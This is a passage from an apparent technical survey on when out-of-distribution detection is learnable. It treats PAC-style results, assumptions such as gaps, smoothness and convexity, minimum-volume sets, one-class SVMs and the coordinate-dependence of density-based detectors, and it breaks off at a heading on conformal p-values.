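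In ordinary PAC learning, if the VC dimension is finite, the learner can output any member of the class that agrees with all the examples. But with ID examples alone, a rectangle much larger than the true one also contains the sample, and it may accept many outliers. The learner therefore has to choose carefully among the members that fit the examples, and a deterministic learner sometimes has to choose one that doesn't fit them all.

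This happens with the class of {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i}. A deterministic learner can choose i by counting the 1s in the sample, since this count usually varies enough to replace a random choice. But suppose 1 has probability 1/n among ID inputs and nearly all the others are 2. More than a third of samples of size n then contain exactly one 1. A deterministic learner that always fits the sample outputs the same {1, 2, i} for all of these samples, so it misses every outlier if the outliers are all at that i. The learner in the proof instead ignores the single 1 and outputs {2}, which adds only about 1/n to the false-alarm rate.

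Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, show that a deterministic proper learner exists only if the class meets the two conditions above and also contains the closure of every single point. These three conditions are sufficient on countable domains, which include any set of inputs that a computer can store exactly. They are not sufficient on some much larger domains. For one class of VC dimension 2, a randomized learner provably exists, but the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic one does.

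### What queries add

Valiant's original learner could also ask whether an input of its choice belonged to the target set. For OOD detection, this would mean constructing an input and asking an expert whether it is in-distribution. Hanneke and colleagues show that such queries make half-spaces learnable in any number of dimensions, including half-planes.

In the plane, the learner starts with the convex hull of the sample. At each corner of the hull, it extends the two adjoining edges and adds a third line to form a triangle around the whole hull. At the corner closest to the boundary of the true half-plane, and possibly at others, such a triangle lies inside the half-plane. The learner tests a triangle by querying its three corners, because a half-plane that contains all three also contains the rest of the triangle. It outputs the first triangle whose corners are all in the half-plane. This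 triangle contains no outliers, and its false-alarm rate falls as the sample grows because triangles have finite VC dimension.

In d dimensions, the method needs roughly d²/ε examples and d³ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, but it does not run in polynomial time. It also needs answers about artificial inputs, and an expert may be unable to tell whether a synthetic image halfway between two photographs is in-distribution.

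Queries do not help with every class. If the ID region may be the entire domain or the domain with any one point removed, each query reveals only whether the queried point is missing. Half-spaces on strings of d binary features are similarly difficult if the queries must also be such strings, because the strings are the corners of a d-dimensional cube and a half-space can exclude any single corner. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can succeed on this class with a number of examples and queries polynomial in d.

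### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all domains, and their theorem applies to rectangles. The 351 readings are enough for the machine only because its domain space is limited to domains in which some rectangle separates ID inputs from outliers. This excludes every domain where the two overlap.

Excluding overlap is not enough. Suppose ID inputs are at the four corners of a square and all outliers are at its centre. The supports are disjoint, but any rectangle that contains the corners also contains the centre. A rectangle can therefore have no false alarms or no misses, but not both, so the linear condition fails. Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri say that it relies on this kind of mismatch between the domains and a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension.

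Even when a perfect detector is always in the class, the ID data may not be enough to find it. Fang and colleagues conjectured that finite VC dimension is sufficient in the realizable case. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using the interval with one point removed. Half-planes are also a counterexample, as Geréb-Graus's characterization had already implied in 1989.

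## Which assumptions about the data make detection learnable?

Detection is not learnable with half-planes because the ID inputs can all lie on a circle, with the outliers at a single point between them. Such cases are impossible if ID inputs must fill their region or outliers must lie some distance from it. These assumptions can make detection learnable even when the possible ID regions fail the intersection test.

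### A known list of in-distribution sources

Suppose a factory uses three models of machine, and its engineers know the distribution of normal readings for each model. They need a detector for one machine but don't know which model it is. For each model, they have a detector that accepts nearly all normal readings and catches nearly all the faults that model can develop. They then need the training data only to work out which model the machine is.

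Fang and colleagues study the general version, in which the domain space contains finitely many ID distributions. Each may occur with several outlier distributions and at any mixing weight α below 1. Their compatibility condition requires that, for every ID distribution and every ε > 0, a single hypothesis in the class has

- an ID risk within ε of the lowest in the class, and
- an OOD risk within ε of the lowest in the class, for every outlier distribution paired with that ID distribution.

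The linear condition applies to each ID–OOD pair separately, while compatibility requires a single hypothesis to work for all outliers that might accompany the same ID data. The earlier class containing only {0, 1} and {0, 2} violates compatibility when every ID input is 0, because neither set works for both outliers at 1 and outliers at 2.

If the inputs are bounded, compatibility is sufficient for learnability. For each ID distribution, the learner in the proof stores a reference sample and a list of increasingly good detectors. Given n training examples, it finds the reference sample closest to them and outputs the n-th detector on the corresponding list, whose ID and OOD risks are within 2/n of their minima. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that can be estimated from samples. Because there are finitely many ID distributions, any two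 are at least some distance c > 0 apart, so the probability of choosing the wrong one shrinks to zero as n grows.

The excess risk is at most of order 1/√(n^(1−θ)) for any θ between 0 and 1, so the rate can be made arbitrarily close to 1/√n. The proof uses Markov's inequality, and a sharper inequality would show that the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with n. The bound depends on c in either case, so two similar ID distributions may take many examples to tell apart.

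Fang and colleagues also state that compatibility is necessary. Suppose detection is learnable and an ID distribution has k possible outlier distributions. The learner's average excess is at most ε(n) for the ID risk and for each of the k OOD risks, so the average sum of these excesses is at most (k + 1)·ε(n). For at least one sample, the sum is no larger than its average, so the learner's output for that sample is near-optimal for all k + 1 risks at once.

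This argument works only if k is finite. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and all outliers are at one of the points 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on. Each detector in the class accepts the ID interval and exactly one of these points, so it misses every outlier when the outliers are at that point, and compatibility fails. But the learner can use the digits of its examples as random numbers to choose among N different detectors, which brings its average miss rate down to 1/N or less wherever the outliers are. Detection is therefore learnable, and compatibility is necessary only when each ID distribution has finitely many outlier distributions.

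Fang and colleagues motivate the finite list by noting that developers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But their learner must know every possible ID distribution in advance, along with a good detector for each, and a developer with a new dataset usually has no such list. If there are infinitely many ID distributions, compatibility is no longer sufficient. In the half-plane example, some half-plane separates the outlier from all the other points on the circle, so compatibility holds, but detection is still not learnable.

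### Inputs that fill the space

Fang and colleagues have another positive result that allows infinitely many ID distributions but limits how unevenly inputs can be spread. Take a space of finite volume, such as the unit square. In every domain, an even mixture of ID inputs and outliers must have a density between 1/b and b throughout the space. If detection is also realizable and the class has finite VC dimension, it is uniformly learnable, again at a rate just short of 1/√n. (The theorem allows measures other than volume. With several ID classes, it uses the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels.)

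The learner chooses the detector that accepts the smallest volume among those in the class that accept every training example. Because the VC dimension is finite, all the detectors that accept every training example probably have a false-alarm rate of at most ε if the sample is large enough. With a single ID class, the density limits then also bound the miss rate.

No outliers occur in the true ID region, so the ID density there is twice the mixture's density and therefore at least 2/b. The part of the region that the detector wrongly flags has ID probability at most ε, so its volume is at most bε/2. The true region contains every training example, so the region that the chosen detector accepts is no larger than the true region. The volume it wrongly accepts is therefore no larger than the volume it wrongly flags. The outlier density is at most 2b, so the miss rate is at most 2b × bε/2 =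 b²ε.

If the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the miss rate is at most 0.9% when b is 3 and at most 10% when b is 10. The learner in the published proof estimates volumes from a fixed set of reference points, which adds some error.

Under these assumptions, which rule out ID inputs that all lie on a circle and outliers that all lie at one point, half-planes in the unit square become learnable. The limit on outliers is harder to justify, because it would be violated by a new kind of fault that always produces the same reading, or by an attacker who keeps submitting one input just outside the boundary.

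Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUC. They also show that the density limits cannot replace realizability for the ReLU networks and scores discussed earlier. In a space with these limits, learnability is equivalent to realizability, to the linear condition and to compatibility, provided there is a single ID class and, for each domain, some network attains the lowest risk.

### Accept only what cannot be an outlier

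Garov and Chaudhuri place no limit on the class, so a detector may accept any set of inputs. They start from a general rule, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. Given a sample S, the procedure considers every domain in the domain space whose ID support contains S. It accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of all these domains. Here, a point belongs to a distribution's support if every neighbourhood of the point has positive probability.

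Like the closure algorithm, this procedure never accepts an outlier, because the actual domain is one of those considered. Detection is learnable this way if the false-alarm rate also goes to zero in every domain, and uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for all of them.

If the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, any point outside the sample could be an outlier. The procedure then fails because it accepts only the training examples, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every other learner fails too. Further assumptions let the procedure accept points outside the sample.

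### A known gap

In far-OOD detection, the ID and OOD supports are more than some distance τ apart, so every point within τ of a training example is safe to accept. A point x further than τ from every example could be an outlier, since the ID inputs might occur only at the examples and the outliers only at x. The procedure therefore accepts only the points within τ of a training example.

We can bound the average false-alarm rate by dividing the ID region into r cells, so that no two points in a cell are more than τ apart. One example makes the detector accept its whole cell, so false alarms occur only in cells without examples. A cell with ID probability p has probability (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−np) of containing none of the n examples, so it adds at most p·e^(−np) to the average false-alarm rate. This is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). Adding up the cells gives a bound of r/(e·n),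 which Fang and colleagues use in several of their proofs.

On the unit interval with τ = 0.1, ten cells of length 0.1 are enough. The miss rate is zero, and after 1,000 examples the average false-alarm rate is at most 10/(1,000e), or about 0.4%, for any ID distribution on the interval.

Applying the same argument to the ten-dimensional unit cube takes far more cells. The opposite corners of a ten-dimensional cell with side s are s√10 apart, so s can be at most 0.1/√10, or about 0.032. That means 32 cells along each dimension and 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells overall. A bound of 0.4% requires 100 examples per cell, or about 10¹⁷ examples in total.

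A better rule cannot remove the problem in the worst case. Ten positions along each dimension, spaced 0.11 apart, form a grid of 10¹⁰ points, all more than 0.1 from one another. Suppose ID inputs are uniformly distributed over an unknown two-thirds of these points and outliers over the rest. After three billion examples, the learner has seen fewer than half of the ID points and cannot tell the unseen ones from outliers. If it flags every unseen point, its false-alarm rate is above one half, and if it accepts them all, it misses every outlier. The no-free-lunch theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri implies that, for some choice of ID points, the learner's average combined risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When α is at most 1/3, the learner does no better on average for that choice than a detector that accepts everything.

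Detection may be easier to learn on real data because the cells only have to cover the ID support. If all ID inputs in the ten-dimensional cube lie on an unknown line segment of length 1, ten pieces of the segment cover them, and 1,000 examples again give a bound of 0.4%. The same ball rule works wherever the segment is, because the cells appear only in the proof.

The bound needs some structure of this kind to be useful with images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so no dataset could cover the whole space of possible images. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when ID images and outliers clearly differ in content and style, as CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST's handwritten digits do. This does not imply that a realistic number of photographs is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may also face easier conditions than the theory assumes,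 since no adversary chooses the domain in a benchmark.

### If the extent of the data or the gap is unknown

If every ID support has a diameter below a known number R, the number of cells is bounded and far-OOD detection is uniformly learnable. In d dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri use at most M = (2√d·R/τ)^d cells, and

n ≥ (M/ε)·ln(M/δ)

examples are enough. (Their proof has ε instead of δ inside the logarithm, which is a slip.) Fang and colleagues had noted that far-OOD detection is learnable when the whole input space is compact, but here only the ID support has to be bounded, so outliers may lie arbitrarily far away.

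Without a known R, far-OOD detection is only non-uniformly learnable, because ID data may consist of any number of widely separated clusters. The learner can still find out early how much data it needs. It takes one example as a centre, draws (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) more and measures the distance to the furthest. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the ball with this radius around the centre contains at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of ID inputs. For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 148 further examples, whatever the ball's radius. The learner can then count the cells needed to cover the ball and calculate a sufficient sample size.

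The gap τ must be known in advance. Too small a value is safe but requires more data, because halving the radius in ten dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. If the value is too large, the detector may accept outliers as in-distribution.

Assuming only that some gap exists is not enough to make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof that disjoint supports are insufficient uses only domains with a positive gap, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. A learner could slowly shrink the balls as its sample grows, and its error would go to zero in every such domain. But it could not determine when the radius had fallen below the gap, and therefore when to stop.

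### Outliers that become rare near the boundary

Near-OOD detection has no guaranteed gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that smoothness can take its place if the supports are still disjoint. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

for all x and y. With γ = 1, this limits the slope of the density to C. Either the ID density or the outlier density must satisfy the condition for known C and γ.

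Suppose the outlier density is Hölder continuous, meaning that it differs by at most C·r^γ between points a distance r apart. Because it is zero at every in-distribution (ID) example, it is at most C·r^γ within a distance r of one. Outliers can come arbitrarily close to ID data, but few do, so the learner can accept small cells that contain an example and tolerate the few outliers that fall in them. If ID inputs lie on the unit interval, C = 10 and γ = 1, cells of length 0.001 keep the outlier density in accepted cells at or below 0.01. The miss rate is then at most 1%, but the learner has 1,000 cells to fill with examples, compared with ten for cells of length 0.1.

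If the ID density is smooth, it must be low near outliers. A single example no longer makes a cell safe, because a few ID inputs may occur close to the outliers. The learner therefore accepts only cells that contain enough examples. It flags the sparse cells, which together hold little ID probability if the cells are small.

For false-alarm and miss rates of at most 1% with probability 95%, the following sample sizes are sufficient on the unit interval:

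| Assumption | Examples |
|---|---|
| Gap of more than 0.1 | 5,300 |
| Outlier density with slope at most 10 | 990,000 |
| ID density with slope at most 10 | 54 million |

These are upper bounds from the proofs, and a better analysis might lower them. As in the case with a gap, detection is uniformly learnable if the diameter of the ID support has a known bound, and only non-uniformly learnable otherwise.

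Smoothness and disjoint supports are hard to satisfy together. Garov and Chaudhuri give Gaussian distributions as an example of smooth densities, but the support of a Gaussian is the whole space, so if the ID data are Gaussian, no outlier distribution can have a disjoint support.

### Convex in-distribution regions

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex and no outliers lie in it, the learner can safely accept the convex hull of its sample. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. By the same argument as for cuts, (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) examples are enough, or 148 when ε = δ = 0.05.

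In two or more dimensions, the hull can fail completely. Suppose 99% of ID inputs are uniformly distributed on a circle and 1% are spread over the disc inside it. The support is the whole disc, which is convex. As in the half-plane example, the hull leaves out almost all of the circle, so the false-alarm rate never falls below 99%.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can solve this problem, even non-uniformly. Suppose a learner stops after a certain number of examples from the disc. Cutting a thin enough slice off the disc would probably remove none of those examples. The remaining region would still be convex, and all outliers could be at one point on the removed arc. To avoid missing them, the learner must usually flag that point, even when the ID data come from the full disc. The same is true of every point on the circle, so the learner must flag most of the circle, where nearly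 all ID inputs lie.

The problem does not arise if the ID distribution has a density, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume and so no ID inputs fall exactly on it. The proof uses the Tukey depth of a point, which is the smallest ID probability of any half-space containing the point. A point lies outside the hull only if some half-space containing it has no examples. So once every half-space with probability at least λ contains an example, the hull includes all points of depth λ or more. Every interior point has positive depth, so the hull gradually fills the region and the false-alarm rate goes to zero as the sample grows.

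This learnability is only non-uniform. If we replace the circle with a ring whose thickness is one hundred-millionth of its radius, the ID distribution can have a density, but the hull of 1,000 examples still leaves out nearly all of the ring. For any sample size, a thin enough ring has the same effect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other learner is uniform here either. Bounding the diameter does not help, because the ring's diameter is already fixed.

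### What the learner must know in advance

The results on finite lists and limited densities in this table come from Fang and colleagues, and the others from Garov and Chaudhuri.

| Assumptions | Learnability | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many ID distributions, bounded inputs, compatibility | Uniform | The ID distributions and a good detector for each |
| Even mixture with density between 1/b and b, realizable, finite VC dimension | Uniform | The class, how to measure volume, and b to set the sample size |
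| Gap of more than τ | Non-uniform only | τ |
| Gap of more than τ, bounded ID support | Uniform | τ and R |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder ID or outlier density | Non-uniform only | C, γ and which density is smooth |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder ID or outlier density, bounded ID support | Uniform | C, γ, R and which density is smooth |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, one dimension | Uniform | No constants |
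| Disjoint supports, convex ID support with a density, two or more dimensions | Non-uniform only | No constants |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, two or more dimensions | None | – |
| Disjoint supports only | None | – |

"None" and "non-uniform only" describe the largest domain space that satisfies the assumptions. A smaller space may be easier. For example, rectangular ID regions are convex and uniformly learnable in any fixed number of dimensions.

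### What in-distribution data can check

A developer can check the false-alarm rate without any of these assumptions. If a detector accepts 300 fresh ID inputs in a row, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a detector based on goodness-of-fit tests, similarly uses ID data to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

The gap, the upper limit on the outlier density and the smoothness of that density are all assumptions about outliers, so ID data cannot confirm them. They have to come from knowledge of how outliers arise, for example from the physics of a machine's faults.

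Developers can't fully check their assumptions about the ID distribution either, but some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If they underestimate the diameter R, the planned sample may be too small, and they will see the resulting false alarms on fresh ID data. Underestimating C for the ID density may lead the learner to accept cells that contain outliers, and developers can't detect this from ID data.

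It is hard to test whether the support is convex. Suppose the normal readings of a machine form a ring, and a million examples include none from the middle. The sample does not refute convexity, because the support is still convex if one reading in a trillion falls somewhere in the middle. The convex hull covers the middle either way, so it matters whether faults can produce readings there, and the normal readings do not show this.

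Guarantees for newer detectors can depend on similar assumptions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes that the average outlier score is at least Δ above the ID average. It also assumes that the standard deviation σ of ID scores shrinks to zero. This is an idealised form of neural collapse, in which training pulls the features of each class together. If the threshold is Δ/2 above the ID average, Chebyshev's inequality limits the false-alarm rate to at most 4σ²/Δ², which is 4% when Δ is 10σ.

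This inequality does not bound the miss rate, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that the detection risk vanishes. If half the outliers score at the ID average and the other half score 2Δ above it, the average gap is still Δ, but the detector misses half the outliers however small σ becomes. A gap between average scores is a much weaker assumption than the gap between supports in far-OOD detection, which applies to every outlier.

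## What can be guaranteed by limiting false alarms and volume?

Every guarantee about misses so far has rested on assumptions about outliers that ID data cannot confirm. In an older statistical approach that requires less, the developer chooses a false-alarm rate f, such as 5%, and looks for the smallest region that contains the other 95% of ID inputs. The detector flags everything outside this region, so a smaller region leaves less room for outliers to go undetected.

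Measuring the size of a region requires a reference measure μ, which is often ordinary length, area or volume but can also be any distribution over the inputs. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) defines a minimum-volume set as a set G with the lowest μ(G) among all sets with P(G) ≥ 1 − f, where P is the ID distribution. If P is a standard normal distribution and μ is length, the minimum-volume set for f = 5% is the interval [−1.96, 1.96].

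### Why the smallest region is optimal

Suppose P has a density p with respect to μ. A density level set consists of all inputs whose density is above some level t > 0. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on hypothesis testing, implies that any set with at least as much ID probability as a density level set has at least as much volume under μ.

To see why, let A be the level set and B any set with P(B) ≥ P(A). Write A∖B for the part of A outside B, and B∖A for the reverse. The density is above t in A∖B and at most t in B∖A, so

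t·μ(A∖B) ≤ P(A∖B) ≤ P(B∖A) ≤ t·μ(B∖A).

The middle step holds because B has at least as much ID probability as A. It follows that μ(A) ≤ μ(B).

If μ is the probability distribution of the outliers, μ(G) is the miss rate of a detector that accepts G. Accepting the level set then gives the lowest miss rate of any detector with the same or a lower false-alarm rate. For example, suppose ID inputs are standard normal and outliers are uniform between −10 and 10. A detector that accepts [−1.96, 1.96] has a false-alarm rate of 5% and misses 19.6% of outliers. One that accepts everything below 1.645 has the same false-alarm rate but misses 58%.

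Even if the outliers do not follow μ exactly, the miss rate is at most c·μ(G) as long as their density with respect to μ is at most c. An adversary can reach this bound by putting as many outliers in G as the limit allows, so the minimum-volume set also has the lowest worst-case miss rate. In the example, the bound is 39% when c is 2, but once c is above 5.1, all the outliers can lie inside the interval. Fang and colleagues' theorem for limited densities uses volume to bound the miss rate in the same way.

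### Learning the region from examples

Scott and Nowak's learner chooses from a class of sets with VC dimension V. Let

φ = √(32·(V·ln n + ln(8/δ))/n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every set in the class, the fraction of the n examples it contains is within φ of its ID probability. The learner picks the smallest set that contains at least a fraction 1 − f − φ of the examples. When the first condition holds, every set in the class with a false-alarm rate of at most f meets this threshold, so the chosen set is no larger than the smallest of them. The chosen set's false-alarm rate is then at most f + 2φ.

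For rectangles in the plane, V is 4. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.044, so a target false-alarm rate of 5% guarantees only that the rate is at most 13.8%. The constants in this bound are loose, and a test on separate ID data gives a much tighter bound. The learner can also shift the error from false alarms to volume by requiring the region to contain a fraction 1 − f + φ of the examples. The false-alarm rate is then at most f, but the region may be as large as the smallest one in the class with ID probability 1 − f + 2φ.

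Finite VC dimension is enough here, so the method works even for half-planes within a bounded area, which fail the intersection test for learning from ID examples alone. The target depends only on P and μ, and the learner has a sample from P and knows μ.

A fixed class of sets may not contain a good approximation to the true minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak therefore let the class grow with the sample size n, and prove that the volume and the ID probability then converge to their optimal values for every ID distribution. If the density is bounded and the set has a reasonably smooth boundary, the error of their decision-tree method shrinks like (ln n/n)^(1/d) in d dimensions. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data in two dimensions and a thousand times as much in ten. If the density varies with only d′ ≥ 2 of the features, d′ replaces d in this rate, even if the relevant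 features are not specified in advance.

### Excess mass and plug-in estimates

In the 1990s, Wolfgang Polonik and Alexandre Tsybakov studied level sets with a fixed level t instead of a fixed false-alarm rate. They used the excess mass of a set G,

P(G) − t·μ(G).

Each input x in G contributes p(x) − t to the excess mass, so the excess mass is largest when G is the level set, which contains exactly the inputs with a positive contribution. A learner replaces P(G) with the fraction of examples in G and maximises over a class of sets, such as all convex sets or all ellipsoids.

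A plug-in method instead estimates the density everywhere and accepts the inputs where the estimate is above t. If the estimate is within s of the true density everywhere, the method can only misclassify inputs whose true density is within s of t. Polonik and Tsybakov assumed that these inputs have a total volume of at most C·s^q for small s. A standard normal density equals 0.058 at ±1.96 and falls steeply there, so with t = 0.058, an error of 0.01 moves each end of the accepted interval by less than 0.1. If the density is flat at t, a tiny error can add or remove the whole flat region.

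This method also converges more slowly in high dimensions. Suppose the density has a bounded slope and the learner estimates it by counting the examples in cells of side h. Variation within a cell causes an error of order h, and random sampling adds one of order 1/√(n·h^d). The best choice of h makes the two errors about equal, each of order n^(−1/(d+2)), so the volume of wrongly classified inputs is of order n^(−q/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For q = 1 and d = 10, halving this volume takes about 4,000 times as much data.

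Restricting the class of sets reduces the data needed, but the computation can remain hard. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) study balls in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*. A sample size polynomial in the dimension d is enough for balls, but finding the smallest ball that contains a given fraction of the points is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that outputs balls can even guarantee a radius within a factor 1 + d^(−ε) of the smallest possible, for any constant ε > 0.

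Gao and colleagues get around this by outputting an ellipsoid. Their algorithm shrinks the directions in which the data vary most, fits a ball around the mean and then reverses the shrinking. For a fixed coverage target, the d-th root of the ellipsoid's volume is within a factor of about 1 + d^(−1/3) of the best ball's. The ellipsoid's volume can still be much larger than the ball's, because in 1,000 dimensions a 1% increase in radius multiplies a ball's volume by about 21,000.

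### Classification against artificial outliers

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) reduces the search for a level set to ordinary classification. The learner labels its examples as ID, draws artificial points from μ and labels those as outliers. It weights errors on the ID examples by 1/(1 + t) and errors on the artificial points by t/(1 + t). Flagging an input x then adds p(x)/(1 + t) to the weighted error and accepting it adds t/(1 + t), so the best classifier accepts exactly the inputs with p(x) > t.

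In the example with uniform outliers, the ID density at ±1.96 is 1.17 times the outlier density. Weighting ID examples at 46% and artificial points at 54% therefore gives the interval [−1.96, 1.96].

The weighted error is the combined risk R_α from the theory of OOD detection, with α = t/(1 + t) and μ as the outlier distribution. The impossibility theorems do not apply here because they require the mixing weight or the outlier distribution to be unknown, and both are known. This leaves an agnostic classification problem, which is learnable for any class with finite VC dimension.

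The weighted error also equals (1 − excess mass)/(1 + t), so developers can compare detectors on held-out ID data and artificial points. Steinwart and colleagues point out that no known method can estimate from ID data how much an accepted region differs from the true level set.

A developer could also limit the volume and minimise false alarms. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) determines how fast a learner's false-alarm rate can approach the minimum when the limit is below 1/2 and μ is known. If the class contains two sets, neither inside the other, and some input lies outside both, then for some μ the worst-case excess false-alarm rate shrinks no faster than about √(V/n). Every class with VC dimension 3 or more meets this condition. For nested sets, such as thresholds on a fixed score, the excess shrinks at least as fast as V/n. It is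 zero if one set within the volume limit contains all the others within the limit, because the developer can find that set from μ alone.

Uniform artificial points become less useful in high dimensions because they rarely land near the data. Suppose there are 100 features, each between 0 and 1, and ID inputs fill the cube where every feature is below 0.9. Only about 27 in a million artificial points fall inside that cube. If ID inputs instead fill the cube where every feature is below 0.5, almost none do, so a detector can accept far too large a region and still appear to have no misses. Such a detector catches nearly all uniform outliers, but for a photo classifier those are images of random noise, which are much easier to detect than a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

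### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a simple region that leaves out a chosen share of ID inputs, without estimating a density or drawing artificial points. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, represents each input x by a feature vector Φ(x) and accepts it if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. It chooses w, ρ and the slack variables ξ₁, …, ξ_n to minimise

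½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn))·(ξ₁ + … + ξ_n),

subject to w·Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example x_i. This separates most examples from the origin by a wide margin. The slack ξ_i measures how far an example falls on the wrong side.

The parameter ν limits how many of the n training examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary. At the optimum, w is a weighted average of the vectors Φ(x_i), with each weight at most 1/(νn). Every example on the wrong side has this maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so there can be at most νn such examples. With ν = 0.05, the detector flags at most 5% of its training examples, although the false-alarm rate on new inputs may be higher.

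With the commonly used Gaussian kernel, w·Φ(x) is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the examples, so the accepted region resembles a plug-in level set. Scott and Nowak cite a proof by Régis Vert and Jean-Philippe Vert that the method converges to a density level set. An earlier account of the method, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, argues that finding a region is easier than estimating a density and is possible even when no density exists. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) examines both this method and classification against artificial points.

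### Volume depends on the coordinates

The choice of μ is easy to overlook when μ is ordinary volume. Suppose ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and we replace each input x with its cumulative probability z, the share of the distribution below x. Then z is uniform between 0 and 1, so every subset of that interval that contains 95% of ID inputs has length 0.95.

The interval [−1.96, 1.96] becomes [0.025, 0.975], which is now one of many smallest sets. Another contains everything except values between 0.475 and 0.525. A detector that accepts this set has the same false-alarm rate, but it flags only inputs between about −0.06 and 0.06, the most typical values of x.

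The mapping z = g(x) loses no information, but it stretches some parts of the line and compresses others, so the density at g(x) is p(x)/|g′(x)|. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data, a detector's decision about an input should be the same in any continuous, invertible coordinates. Density thresholds violate this principle even if the density model is perfect.

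Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can make density rank inputs in almost any order. The ID density p must be positive throughout a convex space, and the desired score s(x) can be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, stretching the line by a factor p(x)/s(x) at each point changes the density from p(x) to p(x) ÷ (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x). In higher dimensions, stretching one coordinate is enough, so changing how an image format encodes a single pixel value could reverse the whole ranking.

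Requiring the features to follow a known distribution doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if learned features follow a standard normal distribution, an unusual input may still lie at the centre.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all pixels are close to black, and their colours are spread evenly over a cube of side 10 in colour space. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, with a colour in a cube of side 1. The white pixels stand out to the eye but have the same density as the black ones, which are 1,000 times as common and occupy 1,000 times the volume. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also within a cube of side 1, and a density threshold flags only these dark grey pixels. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*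 (2022) gives other cases in which a change of variables defeats density-based detectors.

### Replies to the coordinate objection

The optimality proof still holds if the developer specifies an outlier distribution and transforms it along with the data. For outliers with density q, the best detector accepts inputs with a high ratio p/q, and this ratio is the same in all coordinates because stretching affects both densities equally. In the cumulative coordinate z, the uniform outliers between −10 and 10 are concentrated near 0 and 1, and the detector still accepts the inputs that were in [−1.96, 1.96] in the original coordinate. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios, and Steinwart and colleagues had already emphasised that μ is part of the definition of an anomaly. The drawback is that the developer has to guess how outliers are distributed.

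Another reply is to assume that ID data and outliers have disjoint supports, since a region with zero ID probability has zero probability in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere. The resulting overlap may be too small to cause many errors, but density models also assign positive density everywhere in practice. The developer therefore still has to choose a threshold, and which inputs fall below it depends on the coordinates.

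A third option is to look for better coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that ranking inputs by ID density gives the highest possible AUC if outliers are uniform in the coordinates used. Järve, Haavel and Kull trained a diffusion model to estimate density over an image classifier's internal features instead of over pixels, and tested two density scores. The table compares these scores with the best of six established detectors for each task.

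| ID data and type of outlier | Density scores (AUC) | Best established detector (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.87 and 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 0.64 and 0.71 | 0.94 |

On ImageNet-200, even a single Gaussian fitted to the same features did better than the diffusion model, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.77. Poor density estimation therefore probably contributed to the low scores, as Järve and colleagues suggest, and the results do not show whether these features are good coordinates.

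Järve and colleagues also conjecture that a change of coordinates can always make the outliers uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's methods confirm this for outliers with a positive density on a convex region, because the outliers' cumulative probabilities can serve as the new coordinates. But calculating them requires knowing the outlier distribution.

### Conformal p-values

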